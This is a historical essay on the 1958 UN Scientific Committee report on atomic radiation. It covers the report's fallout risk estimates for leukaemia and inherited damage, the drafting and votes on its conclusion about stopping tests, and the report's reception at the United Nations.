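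Strontium-90 from fallout irradiates the marrow slowly over a lifetime, whereas the bombs irradiated the survivors within seconds and the patients received their X-rays in courses of treatment to part of the body. Researchers also knew little about how much radiation each survivor had received. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) describes the first set of dose estimates, from 1957, as tentative and rarely used. The long-term study of a fixed group of survivors, which has since become the main source of evidence, began only in 1958.

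The experts ignored any recovery between exposures and assumed that a given dose had the same effect however quickly it arrived and however many portions it came in. They also assumed that a single dose of 1 rem to all the red marrow would cause 1.5 cases of leukaemia a year in every million people exposed, for 15 years. This comes to 22.5 cases per million people per rem.

The 15-year limit was a judgment based on data from Hiroshima, which suggested that the yearly rate of new cases fell after about ten years. If the risk had instead stayed constant for life, the average person, with 35 years left to live, would have had 2.3 times the estimated risk. The experts also overestimated the risk, by a smaller amount, because they applied the full 15 years to everyone, including the fifth of their model population who would die sooner.

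### Calculating with and without a threshold

For leukaemia, the experts considered two cases, one with a threshold between 0 and 400 rem and one with no threshold. They chose these cases for their extreme results and did not suggest that either was more likely than other possibilities.

Without a threshold, the number of cases is the risk per rem multiplied by the population and the average marrow dose. Under assumption (b), in which testing continued at the average rate of 1954 to 1958, each year of tests would eventually give people on a milk diet about 12 mrem. For a world population of 3 billion, the calculation is

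1.5 cases a year × 15 years = 22.5 cases per million people per rem

22.5 × 3,000 million people = 67,500 cases per rem

67,500 × 0.012 rem = about 810 cases

The experts' own figure is 820, because they rounded the dose less. It includes all the cases that one year of tests would ever cause, spread over several decades. If everyone ate the rice diet, the total would be 4,920. Under assumption (a), which implies much less testing, the total is 365, or 2,190 if everyone ate the rice diet. The experts applied the same formula to natural radiation, at about 100 mrem a year, and got 6,800 cases for each year of exposure.

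If there was a threshold, fallout could cause leukaemia only in people whose total dose exceeded it. The experts' largest 70-year average, 6,760 mrem, would mean about 68 rem in the most heavily exposed parts of the marrow. Natural radiation would add about 7 rem over that period, for a total of 75 rem. This is far below a threshold of 400 rem, so it would cause no leukaemia. If the threshold was 50 rem, some people would exceed it, and more would in places where fallout was heavier than average.

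The experts did not estimate how many cases there would be if a threshold dose existed. That would have required knowing the threshold and counting the people whose total dose from all sources exceeded it, only a small fraction of whom would fall ill. A low threshold might also give little protection, because natural radiation alone would eventually take most people past any threshold below about 7 rem.

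A year of tests might cause several thousand cases of leukaemia or none. The experts could not narrow this range by measuring fallout more carefully, because they did not know how the disease begins.

### Inherited damage and the doubling dose

For inherited damage, the experts considered only the case without a threshold. They estimated the damage per rem using the doubling dose, which is the amount of radiation that would eventually double the natural number of harmful mutations if every generation received it before having children.

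The method needs two numbers, and the experts had only rough ranges for both:

- the doubling dose, which they put between 10 and 100 rem
- the share of births already affected by natural mutations, which they put between 1 and 4 per cent

The lowest estimate combines a doubling dose of 100 rem with a natural share of 1 per cent. If all parents received 100 rem, an extra 1 per cent of births would eventually be affected. If they received 1 rem, the increase would be 0.01 per cent, or 100 in every million births. Only people who have not yet had their children can pass on the damage. In the experts' model everyone has children at 30 and dies at 70, so these people make up three-sevenths of the population. A dose of 1 rem to a million people of all ages therefore leads to about 43 affected births, counted over all later generations.

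The highest estimate combines a doubling dose of 10 rem with a natural share of 4 per cent. The damage per rem is then ten times as large relative to the natural damage, which is itself four times as great, so the result is 40 times as high, or about 1,710 per million people per rem.

The experts multiplied these rates by a population of 5 billion and by 5.3 mrem, the gonad dose from one year of tests under assumption (b). They got between 1,140 and 45,600 serious genetic effects. The table compares these results with the totals for leukaemia.

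| Total cases, assuming no threshold | One year of natural radiation | One year of tests, assumption (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, milk diet | 6,800 | 820 |
| Leukaemia, rice diet | 6,800 | 4,920 |
| Inherited damage, lowest estimate | 21,500 | 1,140 |
| Inherited damage, highest estimate | 860,000 | 45,600 |

The leukaemia and genetic figures are not quite comparable, since the experts assumed a population of 3 billion for leukaemia and 5 billion for inherited damage. They did not explain the difference, but presumably expected the population to grow before most of the inherited damage appeared. With 3 billion people, the genetic range would be about 680 to 27,400.

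The genetic range also allows only for uncertainty about biology, because the experts used a single value for the dose and left out carbon-14. They expected the carbon-14 already released to give a dose of 40 to 80 mrem, which by their formula would lead to between about 9,000 and 690,000 genetic cases if the population stayed at 5 billion throughout.

Other scientists did publish estimates that year of the total harm from carbon-14. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) describes a calculation published in June 1958 by Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, that carbon-14 from 50 megatons of tests would seriously harm about 330,000 people. He included cancer as well as inherited disease, and assumed a future population of 30 billion. A few months later, the American chemist Linus Pauling estimated that carbon-14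 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects.

At the United Nations' *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), on 5 December, the Swedish delegate, Rolf Sievert, reported that recent investigations had also cast doubt on the assumption of proportionality for very small doses spread over long periods. If leukaemia also began with mutations, he added, the long-term effect of small amounts of caesium and strontium might prove negligible. In the same speech, however, he described highly radioactive particles that could kill the cells they touched within hours, and said that Swedish measurements in the upper atmosphere had reached five times the previous maximum.

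### How the experts and the Committee presented the numbers

The experts described their totals as numbers that "cannot be ruled out on the basis of present knowledge". They could not say how probable their assumptions were, so they warned that the totals did not represent "the expected result, not even the likely one". They left figures such as 4,920 unrounded so that other scientists could check the arithmetic, and said the digits did not reflect the real uncertainty.

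The totals left out carbon-14 and every cancer except leukaemia, so they were not upper limits. A reader could fairly conclude that a year of tests might cause thousands of serious illnesses, but the calculation did not show that it would, or rule out more.

In Annex D the Committee had considered the generation that would be most heavily exposed, and estimated how many cases might occur in a year. Arthur Lall of India said in the December debate that no international document had made such quantitative estimates before. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, which the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, sent in May 1958, lists the figures in the draft at that time. Under the most unfavourable assumptions, continued tests could cause the following number of cases each year:

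- 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia
- 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours
- 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects

Lodge noted that these figures were tentative. They are higher than the totals in the working paper, although its experts thought the finished Annex D's results were "not far from" their own. The two kinds of figure can be compared because, at equilibrium, the cases in any one year, like the doses, equal the total from one year of tests. Part of the difference for leukaemia may arise because the Committee assumed in Annex D that all the calcium in the body contained as much strontium-90 as the current diet. The experts called this an overestimate, and their own method gave about half the marrow dose.

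The working paper gave no estimate for bone tumours. Their risk depends on the dose to the bone itself, which the experts put at 2.5 mrem a year for each strontium unit, about four times the dose to the marrow. The draft also mentioned possible effects on intelligence and lifespan, and suggested that children and embryos were probably more sensitive to radiation than adults.

The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, used a much larger number in the December debate. According to the United Nations record, he said the Committee's findings indicated that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a single generation. Over 30 years, this is 125,000 cases a year. The three ranges in the May draft add up to between 9,000 and 320,000 cases a year, so Zorin's number is within that combined range. But the record of his speech gives no lower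 figure and does not mention that leukaemia might have a threshold.

The Committee said in its report that its estimates could be wrong in either direction. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a news story of 11 August 1958, quotes several of the relevant passages. The Committee urged "great caution in view of a possible underestimation", but added that it might instead be exaggerating the danger of long exposure to low levels of radiation. It also stated that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause harmful genetic effects, "and perhaps also somatic effects", meaning effects in the exposed person's own body, such as leukaemia. It wrote "perhaps" because it was still an open question whether there was a threshold dose below which somatic effects did not occur.

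### Comparison with natural and medical radiation

Lodge acknowledged that, by the Committee's figures, testing posed only a fraction of the health hazard posed by natural and medical radiation. James Barco, the American delegate in the December debate, said the Committee's table of doses from different sources closely matched the one the US National Academy of Sciences had published in 1956.

How fallout compares with natural radiation depends on the type of harm and on diet. In the working paper, a year of tests causes about 5 per cent as much inherited damage as a year of natural radiation. For leukaemia, the figure is 12 per cent on a milk diet and 72 per cent for people in Asia who got most of their calcium from rice.

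Spender's 1955 figure for medical X-rays works out at about 17 mrem a year. The 5.3 mrem from a year of tests is about a third of this.

The comparison with natural radiation was also more certain than the number of cases. The lowest and highest genetic estimates for fallout differ by a factor of 40, but each is about 5 per cent of the matching estimate for natural radiation, because any error in the doubling dose changes the fallout and natural estimates by the same proportion. An official could therefore quote the percentage with some confidence, but could not use it to work out how many people would be harmed.

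A small risk to each person could still mean thousands of cases worldwide. If a year of tests causes 820 cases of leukaemia among 3 billion people, each person's risk is about 1 in 3.7 million. On the rice diet, it is about 1 in 600,000. Ten such years would, on the same assumptions, eventually cause between 8,200 and 49,200 cases.

American officials had a similar argument the following spring. *Effect of Fallout*, a newspaper report on congressional hearings in May 1959, describes an estimate by a Dr. Dunham of 500 "tragedies" a year from fallout, including cancers, hereditary defects and stillbirths. The subcommittee's technical staff thought tests at the 1957–58 rate might quadruple that number. The chairman, Chet Holifield, said the figures justified his committee's concern.

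The Committee itself compared the sources in two other ways, in passages that the N.Z. Press Association quotes. First, natural radiation and fallout reach the whole world, whereas only some people receive medical or occupational doses, though damage to their genes could still spread through the population in later generations. Second, people can change how much radiation they use in medicine and whether they test weapons, but they cannot change natural radiation or remove the debris already in the stratosphere. The second comparison weakens the argument that fallout was harmless because it was small beside natural radiation. Natural radiation may cause more illness, but governments could prevent only the illness caused by human activity.

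The Committee warned that a slow rise in radioactivity might do "appreciable damage to large populations" before anyone could identify it, because the effects of radiation were delayed and often looked like those of other causes.

### What later evidence has changed

The UN experts were right in 1958 to assume that the yearly risk of leukaemia would fall, but their 15-year limit was too short. According to Kamiya and colleagues, extra cases among the Japanese survivors began about two years after the bombings, peaked after six to eight years and then declined rapidly. Extra deaths from leukaemia, mostly acute myeloid leukaemia, have continued for more than 50 years.

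The experts probably erred in the other direction by assuming that risk was proportional to dose. Kamiya and colleagues report that leukaemia among the survivors has generally followed a linear-quadratic curve, in which each additional rem adds more risk at high doses than at low ones. A straight line drawn from heavily exposed people would then overstate the risk from the low doses in fallout. These two errors partly offset each other, and the estimate of 820 to 4,920 cases still seems a reasonable rough guide for leukaemia. The upper part of the threshold range is much harder to defend, because the increase in leukaemia is clear even though only 2 per cent of the survivors in the main study received 1 gray (about 100 rem) or more.

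The report's largest omission was cancers other than leukaemia. The Committee had little chance of including them, because extra deaths from solid cancers, such as those of the lung, breast and stomach, began to appear among the survivors only about ten years after the bombings, and cancer registries in the two cities date from 1958. Von Hippel cites a 2006 estimate by the US National Academies that low-rate exposure of the whole body causes cancer in 5 to 20 per cent of people per sievert (100 rem). The 1958 figure for leukaemia is about 0.2 per cent per sievert.

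Caesium-137 irradiates the whole body, so the gonad dose of 5.3 mrem is a fair substitute for the whole-body dose. If 3 billion people receive that dose, the 2006 estimate gives about 8,000 to 32,000 cancers for each year of tests under assumption (b). This rough calculation assumes, as the 1958 one did, that risk is proportional to dose at low doses. Even without strontium-90, the result is well above the working paper's leukaemia total for either diet.

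von Hippel makes a similar calculation for all the carbon-14 from atmospheric tests and gets between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious health effects, spread over thousands of years. He notes that this leaves out the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains almost no carbon-14 and so dilutes the carbon-14 from the tests. He also expects that no one will be able to detect the extra cases statistically among all those with other causes.

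Later evidence on inherited damage is more reassuring. Researchers have followed about 77,000 children of survivors and other residents of the two cities, and Kamiya and colleagues report no increased risk so far from the parents' exposure, either in disease or at the molecular level. Even a study of this size could miss a small effect, but the results make the highest 1958 estimate very doubtful. That estimate was that a dose of 100 rem to all parents would eventually damage an extra 40 per cent of births. The lowest was an extra 1 per cent. The National Academies' 2006 estimate is 0.3 to 0.47 per cent per sievert (100 rem), but it covers only the first generation of children, whereas the 1958 figures include all later ones, which may explain some of the difference. The study of the survivors' children is also still going on. At the end of 2020, 86 per cent of them were alive, at an average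 age of 63, and many of the diseases that researchers are looking for are most common later in life.

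## How the members agreed on what to say about stopping tests

The last chapter of the Committee's report includes a paragraph on stopping nuclear tests. The members were still disagreeing about it at their final session in June 1958, where the Soviet Union wanted the Committee to call for an immediate end to tests. In the text they adopted, the members stated that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, but that the decision was outside the scope of their work.

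The Committee met in private. Its report includes the two proposals the Committee rejected and the votes on them, but not the arguments. The fullest evidence about the drafting is correspondence between American officials, which shows what the US government expected and feared but little about how other governments chose their positions.

### The drafts of spring 1958

American officials disagreed that spring about how to respond to the coming report. In the US State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, sent on 2 May, Ambassador Lodge complained that the American policy of "always belittling hazards" had let the Soviet Union cast the United States as "the apologist for fallout". This was worse because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was beginning one. Lodge wanted the government to describe the hazards frankly, publish data on worldwide fallout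 promptly, and fully support the Committee's scientific conclusions.

Spiegel, an official in the State Department's atomic energy office, disagreed. He wrote in *Memorandum for the Files by Spiegel (S/AE)* that the government had hidden nothing and that "negligible" was a good word for the risk from fallout. He expected few difficulties from the report unless the Committee had changed it radically since the earlier drafts, because its facts and conclusions were similar to those of the 1956 American and British national studies.

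By the middle of May, Belgium had drafted a conclusion about tests. Lodge's telegram of 14 May, in the U.S. State Department's files, refers to it as paragraph 54 of the current draft and paragraph 45 of an earlier one. He understood that the State Department considered it the "best obtainable under circumstances in committee". This suggests that Washington would have preferred a weaker paragraph, or none, but did not think it could get either. The words Lodge quotes from the draft are almost the same as in the published report, so the main wording seems to have existed nearly four weeks before the final session began.

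Lodge was more worried than Spiegel. He predicted that people inside and outside the UN would treat the paragraph as a call to suspend tests for medical reasons, whatever its exact wording. He also pointed out that the US National Academy of Sciences had qualified its own report with remarks about the security of the West, which a UN report inevitably lacked. A committee with Soviet and Czechoslovak members could hardly have agreed that Western defence justified some fallout. Lodge advised that if the United States was moving towards a suspension of tests, it should announce this before the report came out.

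### The votes in June

The Committee held its fifth session in New York from 9 to 13 June and adopted the report unanimously, according to a progress report by the Atomic Energy Commission. It rejected a Soviet proposal to call for the "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons" and an Indian proposal to declare that nuclear tests were then the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination. Both proposals appear as footnotes in the published report, with each country's vote. The N.Z. Press Association listed the votes in its news story that August.

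| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet: call for an immediate end to tests | 3 (Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic) | 10 (Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States) | 2 (Belgium, India) |
| Indian: name tests as the main source of rising contamination | 5 (Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States) | 5 (Argentina, Australia, Mexico, Sweden, United Kingdom) | 5 (Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic) |

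The United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria had formed in February, held Egypt's former seat. It had a particular reason to worry about tests because France was preparing to explode a bomb in the Sahara. On the last day of the session its representative, Dr A. Halawani, warned that sandstorms there would expose African countries to a grave danger of contamination. The Soviet delegate Zorin cited this statement at the United Nations in December.

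The Soviet proposal would have lost by 7 to 3 even without the votes of the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Some of the seven had close ties to these testing powers. Canada was an American ally, and Australia had allowed British tests on its territory. But Sweden, which was neutral, also voted against the proposal, as did Japan, even though the 1954 Bikini test had injured Japanese fishermen. India abstained although it had been asking for a halt since Nehru's speech of 1954, so a government could evidently want the tests to stop without wanting this Committee to call for it.

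The vote on the Indian proposal is harder to explain. The proposal dealt with the cause of a rise in radiation, which was within the Committee's mandate, and it made no demands. The United States voted for it and the United Kingdom against. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic abstained, although a vote in favour from any one of them would have broken the tie. The news story summarises the Indian draft without quoting it, so the members may also have been voting on wording it left out. Judging by the votes, though, the Western powers were not solely responsible for the proposal's failure.

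### The agreed paragraph

The Committee began the passage with the facts about fallout. It wrote that contamination from nuclear explosions was "a growing increment to world-wide radiation levels", and that this involved "new and largely unknown hazards to present and future populations". It added that the hazards "by their very nature, are beyond the control of the exposed persons". Medical X-rays differ because a patient can in principle refuse them and may benefit from them.

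The conclusion follows from these facts in three steps:

- "All steps designed to minimise irradiation of human populations" will benefit human health.
- Such steps include avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and also "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons".
- Controlling all these sources involves "national and international decisions which lie outside the scope of its work".

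The conclusion is a finding about health because it concerns the effect of an action. To draw a recommendation from it, a reader also has to judge that the benefit to health outweighs whatever a country would lose by giving up tests. In 1958 that depended on whether new weapons made a country safer and whether an opponent would cheat. The Committee had no mandate to consider either question, and knowledge of genetics or bone marrow would not have helped it answer them.

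The members could also agree on the finding without settling how many people fallout would harm. The Committee had concluded that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic damage, which implied that less radiation meant less damage. This established that ending the contamination would do some good, though not how much.

Putting fallout in the same sentence as medical exposure weakened the conclusion, because medical X-rays were the larger source of exposure and a reader could decide that improving hospital practice was more urgent than stopping tests. It also made the paragraph look like general advice on radiation hygiene, with weapons as one example. The pairing resulted from the Assembly's 1955 decision to have the Committee study all ionising radiation together.

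But the Committee treated the two sources differently. For medicine and industry it wanted people to avoid "unnecessary" exposure, which implies that some exposure is necessary, but for weapons it left out that word and referred to ending the contamination altogether. The difference makes sense in a judgment about health alone, since an X-ray can help a doctor find a broken bone or a tumour, whereas fallout has no medical use. Readers who compared the two halves of the sentence could see that the Committee had found no health reason to accept any fallout.

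### What each side could read into it

The Committee's agreed text also differed from the Soviet proposal by referring to an end to "contamination of the environment" instead of an end to "test explosions". A test that released no radioactive material would satisfy the agreed text but not the Soviet proposal.

Lodge noticed this opening in May. He wrote that the United States could reply that it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment. These "clean bombs" got less of their energy from fission and so produced less strontium-90 and caesium-137. He did not expect the reply to relieve much of the pressure for a suspension, and it was weakened further by carbon-14, which clean bombs also produce. Lodge had called the carbon-14 issue a Soviet "propaganda answer to clean bomb". According to Spiegel, the Soviet Union had sent the Committee a report on carbon-14, and American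 experts spent about two weeks studying it. A fully contained underground explosion fitted the wording better than a clean bomb did, because its debris stayed out of the air.

The US Atomic Energy Commission also shortened the passage in its progress report. It quoted the statement that all steps to minimise irradiation would benefit health and the statement that decisions lay outside the Committee's scope, but left out the sentence between them, in which the Committee had named nuclear explosions. The report mentioned that the Committee had voted down the Soviet proposal to call for an end to tests, but not that it had unanimously found that ending the contamination from tests would benefit people's health.

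The Soviet Union exaggerated in the other direction. At the United Nations in December, Zorin said the Committee had concluded that it was "imperative" to halt contamination by nuclear tests. In his view, the Soviet draft had only made the point "more forthrightly" than the majority's text. But the Committee had not called a halt imperative; if it had, the Soviet Union would have had little to add except the word "immediate".

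Other delegates emphasised different parts of the report. Lall of India spoke of its repeated emphasis on "the imperative need to reduce radiation levels throughout the world". This was stronger than the Committee's general conclusion, though closer to it than Zorin's version. Barco of the United States described the report as a guide for doctors, scientists, engineers and governments, and said governments now had a better basis for "their own evaluations". The record of his speech contains no mention of the benefit of ending contamination from tests. Fourie of South Africa stressed the wide margins of uncertainty and said that much of the existing hazard came from civil, medical and industrial uses.

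### Whether restraint helped agreement or weakened the conclusion

The wording may have been restrained either because the Soviet Union and the Western powers would not otherwise have signed the same report, or because the governments that were testing weapons used their seats on the Committee to weaken a conclusion that the evidence would have supported.

Sievert of Sweden gave the best evidence for the view that restraint helped. He told the United Nations in December that the disagreement over paragraph 54 was mainly about the Committee's terms of reference and did not affect the members' unanimity on the science. He became the Committee's chairman in 1958, so he had reason to present it as harmonious. But he was not an apologist for the tests. *From radiology to a world-in-crisis* (Nielsen, 2026) describes his growing concern after the war about fallout and the spread of nuclear technology,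 which led him to try to set up a new, independent body on radiation protection.

The behaviour of the two main opponents also supports this view. The United States accepted a paragraph that its ambassador expected to cause it political difficulty, and its Atomic Energy Commission commented favourably on the report when it came out in August. The Soviet Union lost the vote on its proposal but still joined in adopting the report, and later claimed the conclusion as its own. If the Soviet text had passed, Western governments could have said that the Committee had exceeded its mandate, and might have used this to dismiss the scientific chapters too.

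None of this proves that the agreed wording was the strongest possible. The Soviet Union had accepted a text well short of what it wanted, and the votes do not show how much further the United States would have gone. A Western refusal to sign would also have been politically damaging, because it would have suggested that the governments doing the testing were afraid of the findings.

The case that the testing powers weakened the conclusion rests on the Committee's composition and the American telegrams. The scientists represented governments, and the State Department followed the drafting closely enough to have a view on a single paragraph. It called the Belgian text the "best obtainable", as one would expect from a party trying to limit damage. The testing powers also had an interest in keeping the Committee's role small. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, Shields Warren, the American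 member, told the Secretary-General that the Committee's future work should be "deliberative rather than operational".

But the Soviet Union was also a testing power, and it wanted the stronger wording, possibly out of self-interest. It had announced a suspension of its own tests at the end of March, so a call for "immediate" cessation would have mainly affected the United States and Britain, which were testing that summer. On the Committee's powers, however, the Soviet Union sided with the Americans. Zorin opposed suggestions for an international monitoring service or laboratory, which he said would distract the Committee from its important tasks. Such a service might have made the Committee less dependent on data from the governments it was assessing.

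The evidence better supports the first explanation, at least for the refusal to demand an end to tests. The mandate gave members a genuine reason to reject the Soviet text, and a neutral country with no nuclear weapons voted against it. But political interests probably affected the wording within the limits of the mandate. For instance, the Committee could have said that tests were the main cause of rising contamination without recommending anything. A proposal to say this failed on a tied vote, with the testing powers divided.

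### The charge that the Committee was meant to calm the public

A broader criticism, which the Polish delegate raised in 1955, concerns the purpose of the Committee itself. Historians have since argued that political leaders used bodies like UNSCEAR to restore public trust, and that the Committee served to delay the more radical solution of a test ban. On this view, the restrained paragraph was part of the design, which let governments point to an international study in progress and continue testing until it was finished.

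This account is partly true of American motives. Even when Lodge argued for candour in the US State Department telegram of 2 May, he hoped that regularly publishing the facts would "dispel honest fear and defeat alarmists". He wanted to put the whole issue "in reasonable perspective". Spiegel, who opposed a change of policy, thought the government's existing statements already did this. Both men hoped that people would fear fallout less if they knew more about it.

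If that was the plan, the Americans had begun to doubt it before the report appeared. In his telegram of 14 May, Lodge listed the passages he thought most likely to alarm the public. He acknowledged that few of the facts were entirely new and that many came from the American academy's own report, but he worried that the UN's name would bring them worldwide attention and approval. The United States had helped create an international body partly for its credibility, which would also lead people to believe conclusions the Americans found inconvenient.

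The report seems unlikely to have been written mainly to calm people, because it urged caution in case its estimates were too low, even though it admitted that they might also be too high. The charge that the Committee delayed an end to testing is harder to dismiss, since it took more than two years to produce its assessment and all three nuclear powers tested weapons during that time. But they had also tested before the Committee existed, and there is no good evidence that they would have stopped sooner without it.

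### The stronger wording of 1962

The Committee was more direct in its second comprehensive report, published in 1962. It stated that no effective measures could prevent harm from worldwide contamination by nuclear explosions, and that a final end to nuclear tests would therefore benefit present and future generations.

This is stronger than the 1958 text. The Committee now referred to ending the tests themselves, not just the contamination, and the word "final" ruled out a pause. It also put tests in a separate sentence from its advice on medical and other peaceful uses, and gave a new reason: doctors can shield a patient or use a smaller dose of X-rays, but nobody can shield the world's population from fallout, so the only remedy is to stop producing it. Strictly, this reasoning supports ending only tests that spread radioactive material, though the conclusion covers underground tests too.

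The Committee still described a benefit and did not tell governments to sign anything, but in substance it had moved much closer to the Soviet proposal that ten of its members had rejected four years earlier.

The most likely reason is that the politics had changed more than the science. In June 1958 an end to tests was a Soviet demand that the United States and Britain had not accepted. By 1962 all three countries had spent almost four years negotiating a treaty to end them, so their scientists could call a final end beneficial without taking sides. The voluntary moratorium that began in late 1958 had also collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed within weeks, and the explosions of the next year and a half included some of the largest ever. After that, a statement about a "final" end to tests had a practical meaning it would have lacked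 in 1958, before the three countries had tried stopping together.

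## How the press, governments and the General Assembly received the report

In November 1957 the General Assembly asked the Committee to finish its report as early as possible. It wanted the report to go to every member of the UN and its specialised agencies, and to the second UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to the United Nations record of December 1958, it also put the report on its own agenda for the autumn of 1958. Governments would therefore have to respond to the findings in public, several weeks after newspapers could first report them.

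### August 1958

On 11 August, *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, published an N.Z. Press Association story sent from New York the day before, under the headline "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health". The reporter began by writing that the Committee had said that "to stop nuclear weapons explosions would act to the benefit of human health".

This was blunter than the Committee's own wording, which mentioned medical and industrial exposure before bombs and referred to ending contamination, not explosions. But the reporter then quoted the whole passage, including the Committee's sentence leaving decisions to governments, and listed the votes on the Soviet and Indian proposals. The warnings about uncertainty came last. Someone who read only the headline would have learned that stopping tests was good for health, but not that the estimates were tentative or that ten of the fifteen members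 had refused to call for a halt.

The headline fits Lodge's prediction that people would read the paragraph as a medical argument for suspending tests, but one story is weak evidence of how the world's press covered the report.

The US Atomic Energy Commission welcomed the report, but the American officials' summary omitted the sentence on which the New Zealand newspaper based its headline.

A second scientific document soon drew public attention. On 21 August the Conference of Experts in Geneva concluded that a control system could, within limits, detect violations of a test ban. By the end of the month, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to begin negotiations on 31 October.

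Soviet bloc governments continued to cite fallout as a reason to end nuclear tests. In the Assembly's general debate at the start of October, the delegate of the Ukrainian SSR (1958), which was part of the Soviet Union but had its own UN seat, described a growing concentration of radioactive matter that could cause serious illness and threaten later generations. The delegate said this buildup could stop only if the nuclear powers ended all tests forever.

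### The vote on stopping tests

The Assembly sent both the question of ending tests and the radiation report to its political committee, the First Committee, but as separate agenda items. The committee took up tests in October, under disarmament, and the radiation report in December. Miguel Urquía of El Salvador was chairman and Franz Matsch of Austria was rapporteur for both.

The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 970th Meeting* (1958) records how the disarmament debate ended. Delegates had been arguing for three weeks and had nine draft resolutions to consider when they met on the evening of 31 October, the day the Geneva talks opened. A Dutch motion to close the debate tied at 27 votes to 27, with 27 abstentions. The voting finished after midnight.

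In one of the two most important drafts, the United States, the United Kingdom and fifteen other countries urged the nuclear powers to reach early agreement on suspending tests under effective international control, and not to test while they negotiated. In the other, India and thirteen other countries called for tests to stop immediately and not resume until the powers had agreed on controls.

| Text | For | Against | Abstained |
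|---|---|---|---|
| Western-backed draft: no tests during the talks, and early agreement on a controlled suspension | 49 | 9 | 23 |
| Draft by Austria, Japan and Sweden: hope that the talks succeed | 52 | 9 | 19 |
| Main paragraph of the Indian draft: stop tests now, until there is agreement on controls | 26 | 36 | 19 |

The Soviet bloc cast all nine votes against the Western draft, according to an Associated Press story in The Harvard Crimson, *Western UN Resolution Requests Big Three to End Nuclear Tests*. Arthur Lall of India withdrew the rest of his draft after losing a paragraph that the United States Mission to the United Nations (1958), in a telegram to Washington that night, called the "key operative" one. The Soviet Union also had a draft, for negotiations on an immediate and permanent end to tests, but Zorin did not put it to a vote, saying that members had already shown where they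 stood.

Delegates disagreed mainly about what would happen if the Geneva talks failed. Lall said the negotiators could bring the matter back to the UN. The Venezuelan delegate, Sosa Rodríguez, objected that a government that suffered from the halt would then have to ask the Assembly for permission to resume testing, and that the moral pressure against it would be too great. He also thought that a government content with the halt would have no reason to agree to inspection.

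On the other side, Brucan of Romania had argued earlier that evening that control was a secondary issue, because the United States and Britain were offering to suspend tests for a year at a time and would keep that limit even under a working control system. He had a point, since the Western powers wanted any longer suspension to depend on progress in disarmament as well as on inspection. But his argument does not answer the Venezuelan objection, which applied to any halt that began before the powers had agreed on controls.

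Neither argument depended on how much strontium-90 was in the stratosphere or how many people it might make ill. Radiation did come up. Nosek of Czechoslovakia included an end to further increases in atmospheric radioactivity among the benefits of the Soviet draft. And when Matsch presented the results at the UN General Assembly's *779th Plenary Meeting* (1958), on 4 November, he listed the reasons that delegates had given for treating the matter as urgent:

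- public concern in all countries
- the conclusion of the Committee's report
- the finding by the Conference of Experts that controls were technically practicable
- the opening of the Geneva negotiations

Matsch's list is good evidence that some delegates used the radiation report as a reason to act, but it does not show that the report changed anyone's vote. The speeches that followed suggest that the report mattered little to the main opponents. Allan Noble, for the United Kingdom, based his argument entirely on security. He said each power had to feel that an agreement would make it safer, which required assurance that the others were complying. He praised the technical approach "so successfully adopted at the Geneva Conference of Experts" and did not mention the scientists who had studied fallout. Lodge called a ban without controls "a mere paper prohibition without substance".

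Supporters of an immediate halt did not talk about health that afternoon either. India and its co-sponsors had reintroduced their draft, again without success. Lall defended it by explaining how the UN could step in if the talks broke down. Palamarchuk, for the Ukrainian SSR, said "there is no other criterion" for judging any draft than whether it furthered disarmament. He complained that the Western text encouraged a "purely technical approach" at the expense of political decisions.

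The British were therefore willing to cite scientists on detection but not on fallout. This suited them, but it also reflected what was in dispute. All three nuclear powers had already accepted, through their representatives on the Committee, that ending the contamination would benefit health. They still disagreed about inspection and how long a halt should last, and the Committee had not studied either.

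### How the Committee's fifteen governments voted

In June 1958, the Committee rejected a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to tests. Sievert of Sweden later said that this disagreement had been mainly about the Committee's terms of reference. If he was right, some governments that voted against such a call in a scientific committee might have voted differently in a political one, whose mandate was not in doubt. The roll call on the Indian paragraph also provides a way to check his explanation.

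| Governments | Soviet proposal, June | Indian paragraph, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | For | For |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Japan, Mexico, Sweden | Against | Abstained |
| Belgium | Abstained | Against |
| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Against |

Four governments were more favourable to a halt in testing in the second vote than in the first, which gives Sievert some support. India is the clearest case, because it would not vote for the call for a halt in the Committee but was the leading sponsor of a similar one in the Assembly. The comparison is imperfect, since India's Assembly text tied the halt to an agreement on controls and the Geneva talks had begun in the meantime. Ten of the fifteen governments voted the same way both times, so their votes could reflect their views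 on the mandate, on testing, or both.

All fifteen countries on the committee had adopted the finding that ending contamination from nuclear tests would benefit health. Less than five months later, four of them voted to stop the tests at once, eight voted against and three abstained.

### The radiation debate in December

The First Committee began discussing the radiation report on 5 December. Representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and four other UN agencies attended because of the subject's scientific importance. Six delegates spoke that day, according to the United Nations record, and they drew on different parts of the report.

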